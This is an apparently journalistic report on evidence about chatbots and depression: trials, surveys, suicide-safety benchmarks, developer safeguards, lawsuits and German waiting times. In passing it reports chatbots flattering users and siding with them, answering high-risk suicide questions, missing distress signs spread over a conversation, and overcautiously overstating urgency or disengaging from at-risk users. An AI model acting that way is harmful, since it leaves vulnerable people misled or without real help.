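More recent studies don't settle whether chatbots relieve or worsen distress either. In September 2026, dpa-AFX's *Study Raises Concerns Over Young People Using AI For Emotional Support* (2026) reported that young people who turn to chatbots for emotional support or personal advice may be more likely to have serious emotional problems. The following month, *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no association between depressive symptoms and how often students used AI. Those who used it for chat or companionship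 had slightly more symptoms (a coefficient of 0.039), but the association was stronger for help with writing (0.060) and programming (0.057). Stress over coursework is a likelier explanation for the writing and programming figures than AI use itself, and similar hidden causes could explain the companionship figure.

The most quoted result of the OpenAI and MIT trial has the same weakness. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more dependent on it. But the trial randomly assigned only the form of the chatbot and the topic, and participants chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for initial loneliness, which helps, but a participant whose relationship ended in the second week could still have become both lonelier and more talkative.

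### How a conversation could help

Putting feelings into words might bring relief by turning a vague dread into a problem that a person can examine, but the trials offer little direct evidence for this. The Oxford study tested the effect of the chatbot's manner. People's mood after each conversation was 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale with a warm model than with a cold one, and the difference shrank over the month. Researchers would have to compare talking to a chatbot with writing the same things in a diary to find out whether the telling itself helps and whether it requires a chatbot.

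Structured exercises have better support. Therabot and the programs in the meta-analyses use techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as testing a gloomy belief against the facts. One session may be enough for a narrow problem. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a randomised trial among British and American adults, a single conversation designed to change beliefs about a break-up reduced distress, and the improvement lasted. The trial compared the conversation with questionnaires alone, so some of the benefit could come from attention. Heartbreak was a common topic in the April survey, but few users will have worked through it in this way with ChatGPT.

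Kuta and colleagues found that unstructured conversations did about as well as structured ones, which makes it less certain that the exercises caused the benefit. ChatGPT may have suggested similar exercises without being asked, or the benefit may have come from setting aside time three times a week to think about a problem.

Relief from loneliness is the weakest of the three explanations, though a chatbot may make a lonely evening easier. In a 21-day trial with 183 people, daily conversations with an AI companion reduced loneliness no more than word games did, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students who used a well-being app became less lonely over the semester compared with a control group, but that app is designed to improve well-being more broadly.

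### How it could do harm

The main fear is that chatbots agree too readily and so strengthen distorted beliefs, such as a depressed person's belief that they are worthless. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalised language models, summarises experiments in which AI advice flattered users and took their side more often than advice from people did. People also reported acting on AI advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. But the paper also cites evidence that people seldom adopt moral advice when the AI justifies it badly.

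It is less clear whether agreement makes distorted beliefs worse over time. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, a survey of 952 people, those who used AI several times a day scored markedly higher on a questionnaire about early signs of psychosis (*d* = 0.54). People who had never used AI scored about the same as users overall. People who already have unusual beliefs may use chatbots more often because their families are less willing to listen.

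A second possible route is rumination, repeatedly going over the same worries without resolving them, which is common in depression. A chatbot will discuss the same quarrel for as long as the user wants, whereas a friend eventually changes the subject. One participant told Surgo Health that the chatbot "just repeats it back to me" and did not help with thinking through emotions. The Oxford result fits this explanation, because emotional conversations had worse results than political ones after a month but not after a single session. It would also fit the simpler explanation that a daily conversation about something outside oneself is good for people.

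The evidence for dependence is stronger, at least for its early signs. In the Oxford trial, people who discussed emotions relied on the AI more than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale within a month. About 23% of all participants missed the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that emotional rather than political conversations produce this pattern in one additional person out of every 23, or one out of every 11 if the model is also warm and friendly. This pattern is far from addiction.

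Shi and colleagues also found that daily conversations over 28 days shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. The 981 participants appear to be the same people as in the OpenAI and MIT trial, so this isn't independent confirmation of that trial. In the earlier analysis, Fang and colleagues found that participants given personal topics were slightly *less* emotionally dependent than those who chose their own. The two results are compatible, because a person can prefer to tell a chatbot about a problem without being upset when it is unavailable, but "dependence" clearly covers more than one thing.

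*Chatbots für die psychische Gesundheit* (idw, 2026) describes a review of possible harms that researchers in Essen published in August 2026. They evaluated 119 papers and sorted the risks into five groups, from direct psychiatric dangers to data protection. Alexander Bäuerle, who works at the university's psychosomatic clinic, considers chatbots especially problematic for people who are severely ill or in crisis, because support can start to reinforce existing problems. A review of this kind covers the risks that researchers discuss but doesn't measure how often they occur.

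### A trial for the people in the April survey

A trial for these users should recruit people aged 16 to 39 who have a diagnosis of depression, are currently depressed and already discuss it with a general-purpose chatbot. It would randomly assign them to continue or stop for 12 weeks, and everyone would keep their usual treatment. Zhao and colleagues have shown that blocking AI assistants is feasible, although a new trial would also have to block them on phones. They asked the comparison group to give up AI for one day, which is worth copying because both groups then make some sacrifice.

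Those who stop could keep a guided diary, writing in it as often as they would have used the chatbot. If they did as well as those who kept using the chatbot, the benefit would come from putting things into words, not from the replies. Comparing both groups with a third, who stop and get no diary, would show whether either the chatbot or the diary helps.

Interviewers who don't know which group a participant is in should assess depression at the start, after 12 weeks and after six months. Participants will know whether they are using ChatGPT, so their own ratings alone would not be enough. The researchers should also record rumination, contact with other people and visits to doctors, and have clinicians ready to respond to suicidal thoughts.

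An effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a little over one PHQ-9 point, is about the smallest that would matter to patients. An 80% chance of detecting it requires 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2², or 392, people per group. If a fifth drop out, the study would have to start with 980 participants for two groups or 1,470 for three. Only 185 of the 2,500 people in the April survey qualified, even without requiring current depression, so researchers would have to screen at least 13,000 people for two groups, or recruit through clinics and health insurers.

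Such a trial would show whether existing users are better off with or without their chatbot. The result may not apply to people who have never used one and are waiting for therapy, because starting may not have the opposite effect of stopping. To study that group, researchers could offer a general-purpose chatbot to a random half of the people on a waiting list and a purpose-built program to the other half. This would also test the central claim of the product view.

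## What happens when users have suicidal thoughts

In the April survey, 53% of users with depression reported more thoughts of self-harm or suicide after using a chatbot. The survey can't show whether chatbots caused any of these thoughts. Many of these users were probably getting worse anyway, or opened ChatGPT because the thoughts had returned. In tests of 2026 models, most chatbots recognised a crisis when the user described it plainly, but they often left out part of the help that clinicians wanted them to give. Several also missed distress that emerged gradually.

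Anyone in Germany having suicidal thoughts can call TelefonSeelsorge free at any hour on 0800 111 0 111, or call 112 in an emergency. The help line listed in the Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe release, 0800 33 44 533, gives patients and relatives information about depression.

### Four explanations for the 53%

Each of these explanations could be true of some of the roughly 98 people behind the figure.

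| Explanation | What we should then see | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot caused the increase | Thoughts ease when people stop using it | A trial that randomly assigns some users to stop |
| The illness was getting worse anyway | The same increase in patients who don't use chatbots | A comparison group with equally severe depression |
| People turn to the chatbot when thoughts increase | The increase comes before the conversation | Short questionnaires several times a day, matched to the times of chats |
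| Respondents tend to agree with any statement | Many also agree that their thoughts *decreased* | The opposite statement, shown to a random half |

Someone can truthfully report increased suicidal thoughts after using AI even if the AI did not cause the increase. Suppose a woman's suicidal thoughts grow stronger on a Sunday afternoon, and she tells Gemini about them at eleven that night. If they are still worse at midnight than they were on Saturday, she can report an increase whether Gemini upset her, comforted her a little or made no difference.

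If suicidal thoughts increase after a conversation with a chatbot, the illness might still be the cause, so a comparison group matters. Chat records would show who first mentioned suicide and how the chatbot replied, but not thoughts that users never typed.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, can't account for most of the figure, because even a pessimistic assumption about it leaves about 41%. The large trials of emotional conversations found little average effect on emotional health, so a strong effect on most users is unlikely. But those trials did not specifically recruit people with depression, and a small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a few users.

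The nearest comparison is a British poll of 2,000 adults from late 2025. According to Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, 9% of those who had used chatbots for mental health support said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. That is a share of all such users, while the 53% in the April survey is a share of only those with depression. About 1,220 people in the April survey had talked to a chatbot about psychological problems in the past month, and the 98 make up 8% of them. This share would be higher if users without a diagnosis also had such thoughts.

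So the two polls don't contradict each other. The British wording is also stricter, because respondents had to blame the chatbot.

Suicidal thoughts are common among young people in any case. The technology newsletter Platformer cites a figure from the American organisation NAMI that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. The share will be higher among people with depression, and many of them will look for someone to talk to when the thoughts are strongest. This probably explains much of the 53%. Some conversations could still have made things worse, and researchers can at least test how chatbots reply.

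### When the user describes the danger plainly

Early models often misjudged suicide risk. In 2023, ChatGPT-3.5 rated the risk of a suicide attempt much lower than mental health professionals did, while GPT-4's ratings were close to theirs, according to *Suicide Risk Assessments Through the Eyes of ChatGPT-3.5 Versus ChatGPT-4*. A review of tests on older models, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, found that they assessed very low and very high risk adequately but consistently failed at the levels in between.

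*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) gave each model 112 descriptions of psychiatric cases, some involving suicide risk, and asked how soon the person needed care. Most of the tests took place in March 2026. The models rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were, but in all 23 cases they still recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Given these results, DocCheck exaggerates in writing that self-therapy with AI fails miserably at assessing suicide risk.

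The test was easy in one respect, because each message contained every relevant fact and typically ran to more than 550 words, which few people in a crisis would write. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot.

Of the models' 786 wrong ratings, 763 were too urgent, and the models overstated the urgency of more than half of the routine cases. For a single patient, an unnecessary appointment is better than a missed emergency. But if a chatbot tells someone to go to hospital over ordinary sadness, they may ignore the same advice later when it is right.

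Some questions about suicide are riskier for chatbots to answer than others. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama in March 2026 with 30 questions, asked 100 times each. Clinicians had earlier rated how risky each question would be to answer. The study used both the consumer websites and the API, the programming interface that other companies use to build apps on the same models.

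On their websites, the chatbots directly answered 4.6% of the questions with the highest risk rating and 48.4% of those one level below. Through the API, they directly answered 24.8% and 80.1%. About a quarter of the websites' direct answers at these two levels, or 6% of all website replies to such questions, did not refer the user to a crisis line or a professional. Cantor and colleagues did not rate how harmful the answers were, and some may have contained little more than public statistics. The API results are relevant to mental health apps, because an app built on a well-known model doesn't automatically have the safeguards of that model's own website.

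### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Researchers often use simulated patients to test longer conversations. In VERA-MH, a test that the American mental health company Spring Health helped develop, one language model plays a user with a given level of suicide risk and willingness to talk about it. The chatbot replies, and another model rates the conversation using a clinical checklist.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared this marking with experienced clinicians' judgement in 90 conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the automated marks agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81. Such tests can therefore grade a reply fairly reliably, but the clinicians had mixed opinions on how realistic the simulated users were, and real users may behave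 differently.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026), a larger test, ran 25 models through 718 short conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. Each conversation had its own list of things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, earned 88.4% of the available points, and the median model earned 71.4%. Reference replies by clinicians earned 98.7%, although the clinicians could see the list while writing them.

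The median model met 94.5% of the criteria on avoiding harmful content, but only 46% of those on calming the situation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model had fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians wanted, such as a particular crisis service. Only 5.5% of these incomplete conversations contained no route to human help, which is about 2% of all the conversations where a model had fully recognised the crisis.

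A similar problem appeared in *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), in which a language model and clinicians interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. The model detected safety concerns more often than the clinicians did, but explored them less than half as often. In most runs, the patient disclosed a passive wish to be dead and the model changed the subject. Only 12 clinicians completed the experiment, so the comparison is rough.

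Too much caution could hurt users. Judd (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that an open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of risk, when good clinical practice is to do the opposite. Few people confide in OLMo, but a user who has admitted to suicidal thoughts could feel rejected by any chatbot that responds with only a phone number.

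ChatGPT responded differently in the German case test for the bvvp. Rausch, playing a frustrated teacher, ended her conversation by thanking the chatbot and mentioning in passing a frightening thought from that day. GPT-5.2 recognised the veiled suicidal thought and asked whether she was safe at that moment. It gave her the numbers for TelefonSeelsorge, suggested words she could use on the phone and urged her to tell someone close to her. It would not move on to new topics and insisted that she get help.

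Rausch attributes this to safeguards that OpenAI strengthened after problems with GPT-4o, an earlier model that was popular for "AI therapy" because it was so affirming. Her test was a single conversation with the warning sign in one message. She notes that the test also left out the effect of a chatbot's memory, which can make the relationship feel closer the longer someone uses the chatbot.

### When the signs are scattered through a conversation

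A student asking for help with coursework might mention in separate messages that she is sleeping badly, has stopped eating properly and is missing classes. Together these remarks should worry a listener, even though none of them is an emergency on its own.

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, published in November. With three community mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Each scenario had five warning signs, which the user either put into one message or scattered through an everyday conversation. The support workers decided what a good response would be, from gently suggesting support to interrupting the task.

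GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standard in 26% to 59% of conversations when all the signs appeared together, but in only 3% to 6% when the same signs were scattered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 met it in 68% to 97% of conversations with the signs together and 59% to 87% with them scattered. Since two of the six models did fairly well, the weakness is not inherent in the technology.

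These results are worse than those of the other tests partly because the standard was different. A chatbot that helped with the coursework but didn't mention the lost sleep would fail, even though it had done no direct harm. The panel was also small, with three support workers, and no single sign was meant to amount to a crisis. Still, this test may be the most relevant to the April survey, in which ChatGPT was by far the most popular product and many people used it for more than one purpose.

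The problem may be greater for the youngest respondents. In their review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) at the American service Crisis Text Line write that adolescents typically disclose suicidal thoughts indirectly and gradually. They found no study of real conversations between young people and chatbots.

Companion apps, which are designed for friendship or romance, appear riskier than general-purpose chatbots. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found an average of 15.1 warning-level faults per test conversation in companion apps, compared with 5.0 in general-purpose models.

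Professionals also find risk hard to judge. Peart and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. This does not excuse a chatbot that ignores plain signs, but human care does not detect every risk either.

### What the developers report and have changed

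The best-known figure on suicidal users comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million in February. If the share has stayed the same, at least 1.35 million users a week now have such conversations. Neither that post nor the company's next one, in May, contains a new estimate.

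OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to count. Suppose that 0.10% of users are planning suicide and the detection software catches four-fifths of them, or 0.08% of all users. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of users, the total is 0.15%, and nearly half of those flagged are false alarms. But the estimate also leaves out everyone who has suicidal thoughts without typing anything explicit. It therefore can't be used to confirm or refute the 53% figure, which is for thoughts rather than plans and covers only people with depression.

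According to the same post, an updated GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's rules 91% of the time in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the version released that August. Clinicians who compared replies found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote the rules and chose the conversations, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. According to Peart and colleagues, Anthropic judged 86% of Claude Opus 4.5's responses in such conversations appropriate, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1.

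OpenAI also claims more than 95% reliability in long conversations, based on a test in which people asked for instructions for harming themselves. Peart and colleagues found 3% to 6% for models including GPT-5.5. Both results could be right, because a model can reliably refuse such requests and still overlook a user who mentions one symptom at a time.

Since September 2025, parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can also receive an alert when there are signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a similar option for adults in May, which lets a user name a friend or relative in advance. If the software detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and trained staff aim to review the case in under an hour. The contact then gets a short message that includes none of the conversation.

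The option could reach someone who would never call a stranger, but only if that person set it up before the crisis and the software detects the danger. Character.AI, a companion platform, went further with minors. It said it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November 2025, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

### Lawsuits over deaths

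Several families in North America blame chatbots for a relative's suicide. Parents in California filed a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old died. Peart and colleagues report that Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits from several families over teenagers' suicides. A settlement ends a dispute without a court deciding whether the chatbot contributed to a death.

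The cases against OpenAI are continuing. By February 2026, a court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had announced more. OpenAI asks the public to reserve judgement, arguing that early filings often leave out relevant facts.

On 11 June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that the daughter confided in the chatbot on the night she died and that the mother blames its design. On 16 October, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law announced three more suits in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The claims in all four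 suits are unproven.

Lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots contribute to suicides, because families sue after the worst outcomes and not after conversations that helped. But they can bring in chat records as evidence, which the April survey lacks. Those records might show what a chatbot wrote to someone in the last weeks of their life, though a court would still have to decide whether the messages contributed to the death.

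### Whether a chatbot can interrupt a crisis

Supporters of the access view argue that people find it easier to confide in a machine, and some evidence supports this. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment with a virtual interviewer. Participants who believed it was fully automated were less afraid to disclose things about themselves, and showed sadness more intensely, than those who believed a person was involved.

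In the poll for Mental Health UK, 20% of users also said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential mental health crisis, and 21% said it had given them useful information on managing suicidal thoughts, including help lines. By comparison, 9% said it had triggered such thoughts, and 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide. Both the benefits and the harms are self-reported, and nobody can know for certain that a crisis would have happened without the chatbot. The benefits also don't simply cancel out the harms, because one death outweighs many useful conversations.

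People may not seek help when a chatbot suggests it. Zuromski and colleagues describe interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. The chatbots had suggested calling a crisis line, but none of the adults reported doing so, and some found the suggestion distressing. Such interviews reach few people and may miss those who did call. Still, a test that awards points for giving a phone number doesn't measure whether anyone got help.

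Zuromski and colleagues, who work for a crisis service where people provide support by text message, write that such services reduce distress in the short term, but that there is too little evidence that they reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour. For chatbots, they found no study that had followed young users over time to see whether suicide risk rose or fell.

Crisis lines could partly fill this gap by asking callers, when the conversation allows it, how they found the number. If a noticeable share named a chatbot, that would be the first good evidence that the referrals work. Developers could also publish how many users tap on the help line after ChatGPT displays it.

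## Whether chatbots replace professional care or lead to it

In the April survey, 62% of users with depression thought AI had made a visit to a doctor or psychotherapist unnecessary. That is about 115 people, or roughly one in five of all respondents with a diagnosis. This figure doesn't measure how many stayed away from a doctor they needed. In other surveys, most young people who use chatbots for support also talk to friends, family or professionals. But there is hardly any evidence that ChatGPT and similar systems bring people into treatment.

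### Four things "unnecessary" could mean

According to the release from Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe, these users were "der Meinung" (of the opinion) that AI had made going to a doctor or psychotherapist "überflüssig" (superfluous). They were judging whether a visit was needed, which someone can do without ever having cancelled an appointment. The visit could be anything from a quick question for the family doctor to a course of therapy.

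At least 73 of the 115 had been in psychotherapy at some point, so most of the group already knew how to find a therapist and what therapy is like.

The most worrying possibility is that someone who needs to see a doctor doesn't go. Suppose a woman's depression returns after two good years. She sleeps four hours a night, tells ChatGPT about it, and gets a suggested bedtime routine and reassurance that her exhaustion makes sense. She feels understood and doesn't call her doctor. Treatment takes weeks to work, so every month she waits prolongs the episode, and nobody checks her thyroid or asks about suicidal thoughts. Most people with depression have it more than once, according to *Was kann man tun, damit die Depression wegbleibt?* (Fischer, 2026) in the newspaper taz. For people who already have a diagnosis, a delay would do the most damage during a relapse.

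Other visits are unnecessary. A man who wants to know what a term in his hospital discharge letter means can ask Gemini, which leaves an appointment free for someone else. But depression can distort a patient's judgement of whether a visit is necessary, because guilt is one of its symptoms. A patient who feels like a burden may conclude that the doctor has more deserving people to see.

Some users may have wanted a visit but been unable to get one. Someone who has called twelve practices without success and then finds some relief in talking to a chatbot may call a visit "unnecessary" as a way of accepting the situation. In that case, the harm comes from the shortage of therapists, and the chatbot adds to it only if it leads the person to stop looking or to turn down a place when one becomes available.

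The remaining users may hold this opinion while in treatment. A woman who sees her therapist weekly could agree with the statement because a conversation with ChatGPT saved her an extra call between sessions. Her care continues as before, but she may start saving her most difficult subjects for the chatbot or get conflicting advice from it. In a survey about health in general, Bitkom found that 16% had once disregarded a doctor's recommendation and trusted a chatbot instead.

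All four people would have given the same answer in the survey. Some users may even have turned to AI to prepare for treatment, since 40% of those with depression said they used it to get information on treatment. This 40% and the 62% add up to 102%, so as few as 2% of users with depression could belong to both groups.

### How long patients in Germany wait

The most widely quoted national figure for waiting times is based on insurers' billing data from 2019. The federal chamber of psychotherapists (Bundespsychotherapeutenkammer) calculated from this data that patients waited an average of 142 days between their first consultation and the start of therapy. Its survey of therapists, published in 2018, found a similar average of about 20 weeks, and more than seven months in the Ruhr region.

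The chamber represents therapists and wants the state to license more practices, so it has an interest in showing long waits. But its figures may also understate the problem, because an average wait until therapy begins leaves out everyone who gave up first. Those are the people most likely to have settled for a chatbot.

More recent reports suggest that waits remain long, but they give no new average. In May, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Für eine generelle Explosion psychischer Erkrankungen in der Gesamtbevölkerung* (2026), an interview with the Leipzig psychiatrist Steffi Riedel-Heller, described long waits for psychotherapists and a similarly poor situation for psychiatrists. Riedel-Heller sees no clear evidence of a general explosion in mental illness, so long waits don't prove that more people are ill. In the south-western city of Pforzheim, patients wait up to 18 months, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's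 *Bis zu 18 Monate Wartezeit in Pforzheim* (2026), but this is the maximum for one city and can't be compared with a national average.

The number of people with depression who get no treatment is also uncertain. According to Fischer, more than five million people in Germany have depression each year. The DGPPN reports that 18.9% of people with any mental illness contact a professional within a year. If that share also applied to depression, about four million people would go without such contact. The real number is probably lower, because people with depression are more likely to see a doctor than people with a phobia, for example.

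Waits for psychotherapy could get longer because of a dispute over money. The statutory health insurers want to spend less on it, which raises the question of who needs it most urgently, Dribbusch (2026) wrote in August in *Psychotherapien und Kürzungen*. The government planned to put psychotherapy under a budget, which would limit the total that insurers pay. Once practices reached the limit, they would earn less for extra sessions and have less reason to take on new patients. The Green health politician Paula Piechotta warned that this would lengthen waits, according to *Piechotta warnt vor längeren Wartezeiten auf Psychotherapie* (2026). *GKV-Reform* (2026) reported that the psychotherapists' association DPtV expected care to get worse.

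In October the Bundestag, the German parliament, softened the planned cuts. Therapists will still receive full pay for sessions with some groups, including children, adolescents and the severely ill, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Psychotherapie-Einschnitte werden begrenzt* (2026). Researchers continue to warn about the effects of the remaining savings. Most people in the April survey's age range are adults, and those with mild or moderate depression may not be in a protected group. They are also the patients most likely to manage with a chatbot for a while. But the cuts can't explain the 62%, because the interviews took place in March, months before the vote.

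Access to psychotherapy could also become harder if patients had to see a family doctor first. Someone who finds it hard to talk about depression would then have to explain it to one more person before reaching a therapist. In November the psychotherapists' national assembly called for patients to keep their direct access, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Deutscher Psychotherapeutentag* (2026).

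MOZ's *Gekürzte Honorare* points out that patients elsewhere in Europe have to pay for psychotherapy themselves. German patients are better off once they have a therapy place. A chatbot probably appeals to them mainly because it is available immediately, and less because it is cheap.

### What young Americans do besides using chatbots

The most direct recent evidence comes from a US survey by researchers at Rutgers University and Harvard Medical School, who asked 1,500 people aged 18 to 24 about chatbots, symptoms and where they looked for help. Russell and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Network Open* as *Generative AI chatbot use for mental health support* (2026).

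About a third (34.1%) had used a chatbot for mental health support at some point, and 27% had done so in the past month, according to 24 Канал's *Молодь дедалі частіше звертається до ШІ замість психологів*, a Ukrainian report on the study. The 34.1% figure is close to the best estimate for young adults in Germany. Earlier estimates for young Americans were 22.2% in 2024 and 24.1% in 2025. Nearly four in five of those who had ever used a chatbot this way had done so in the past month, similar to the three-quarters in the April survey.

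After adjustment for other characteristics, recent users had 2.29 times the odds of clinically significant depression symptoms and 1.88 times the odds of clinically significant anxiety symptoms. For example, if 30% of the other respondents had depression symptoms, 2.29 times the odds would mean that about 50% of recent users had them. Like the survey by Perlis and colleagues, this one does not show whether the symptoms or the chatbot use came first.

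Recent users also turned to other people more, by 50% for friends and 63% for family, according to the Ukrainian report. If these are odds ratios, like the figures for symptoms, the actual differences are smaller. For example, if half of the other respondents had turned to friends, 60% of recent users would have done so. Either way, the result doesn't fit the idea that young people who confide in chatbots stop talking to other people.

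The survey found no statistically significant link between chatbot use and seeking professional help. In *Треть молодых людей обращались к чат-ботам за психологической поддержкой*, a summary of the study, the Russian doctor Хусаинов concludes that using chatbots does not lead people to see professionals more often. But the lack of a link also means the study gives no clear sign that users avoid professionals.

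Users in this study had more symptoms, and people with more symptoms normally seek more help. Equal rates of help-seeking could therefore hide some replacement of professional care, unless the researchers accounted for symptoms in this comparison. For example, 40% of people with symptoms might see a professional, compared with 15% of those without. If half of the recent users and 30% of the others had symptoms, we would expect 27.5% of recent users and 22.5% of the others to see a professional. With about 405 recent users and 1,095 others, the margin of error for this five-point difference is also about five points. A survey of this size could easily miss a modest effect in either direction, whether chatbots replace professional care or lead to it.

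The reasons users gave suggest that chatbots could either supplement therapy or replace it. Among those who had used chatbots for support, 58.4% valued being able to do so at any time, 49.6% felt less judged than by people, and 35.9% mentioned the lower cost compared with therapy. The first reason suggests a supplement, since no therapist is always available. The other two are reasons someone might choose a chatbot instead of therapy. John-Patrick Allem of Rutgers, who led the study, also says that embarrassment, cost and difficulty getting an appointment push young people towards chatbots.

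RAND found a clearer link with professional care in its latest survey of Americans aged 12 to 21. Those who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had 1.89 times the odds of having used a chatbot for mental health advice (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03), according to *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026). AJMC (2026), an American journal on managed care, takes this as a sign that chatbots can work alongside formal care. That is reasonable, but distress could also lead young people both to speak to a physician and to use a chatbot.

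HT World's *One in five young people rely on chatbots for health advice* reports that the RAND researchers suspect many young people use chatbots as substitutes because they can't get to a licensed professional. Both interpretations can be right, since they may apply to different people. The same article reports that around 63% of young users had told nobody about using AI this way, so a doctor treating one of them would often not know that the patient was also getting advice from ChatGPT.

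Two other surveys suggest that people add chatbots to the help they already have. In a study in England, nearly 3% of adolescents had used AI chatbots for mental health support. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that AI was supplementing conventional help, not replacing it. Use was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people, who may have less conventional help to supplement. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* reports on a survey of 1,805 American adults. About 35% used AI for mental health support at least once in a typical week, but nearly 60% said they would turn first to family or friends. They may not do so in practice, especially late at night.

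### Whether a recommendation becomes an appointment

Chatbots readily recommend professional help. ChatGPT urged the tester for the psychotherapists' association to see a doctor, and nearly all the errors in the triage test of 15 models overstated the urgency. So the users who considered a visit unnecessary probably didn't hear that from a chatbot. More likely, they felt better after the conversation and drew the conclusion themselves.

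Few studies measure whether people follow a chatbot's recommendation to seek professional care. In the interviews that Zuromski and colleagues describe, none of the adults reported calling the crisis line their chatbot had suggested. Calling a crisis line is different from booking an appointment for next month, but the finding shows that a recommendation may have little effect.

Researchers have also begun to test how chatbots should describe their own limits. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* is a randomised experiment in which participants read short invented scenarios. It examines how promises of privacy and warnings that a chatbot can't replace a professional affect trust and the intention to seek help. Because finding a therapist in Germany can take dozens of calls, a stronger intention to seek help may not lead to an appointment.

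The best evidence that chatbots can lead people to professional care comes from one with a much narrower purpose. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (Habicht et al., 2024) studied a chatbot on the websites of talking-therapy services in England's National Health Service. It asked people about their problems and sent their details to the service as a referral. In data on about 129,400 patients, referrals rose by 15% at services with the chatbot and by 6% at comparable services without it. The increase was larger among some groups that use such services less, including people from ethnic minorities.

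The study was not a randomised trial, and several of the researchers worked for the company that makes the chatbot. The result is still plausible because the chatbot sent the referral for the patient during the conversation. When ChatGPT suggests seeing a therapist, a person with depression still has to find a number, call during office hours and probably call again. More referrals also don't increase the number of therapists, so the same tool in Germany might just make the waiting list longer.

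In Germany, social media has motivated one in six people with depression to look for help, according to the 2025 Barometer from the Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe. A chatbot that answers questions about a first consultation can presumably do the same, but the Foundation has not published an equivalent figure for AI.

### Replacement or bridge

Most young users take their problems to a chatbot as well as to friends, family and sometimes a doctor, which does not fit well with the idea that chatbots either replace professional care or lead to it. The April survey is consistent with this, since 77% of users with depression had been in therapy. Hegerl's warning that people with depression should keep seeing professionals is still sensible, but the 62% figure is weak evidence that large numbers have stopped doing so.

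Chatbots could still replace care for a minority of users, and even a small minority matters when the illness is severe. If a fifth of the 115 had missed a visit they needed, that would be 23 people, about one in eight users with depression. The published data don't rule this out, and neither does the American study, which was too small to detect a modest shift.

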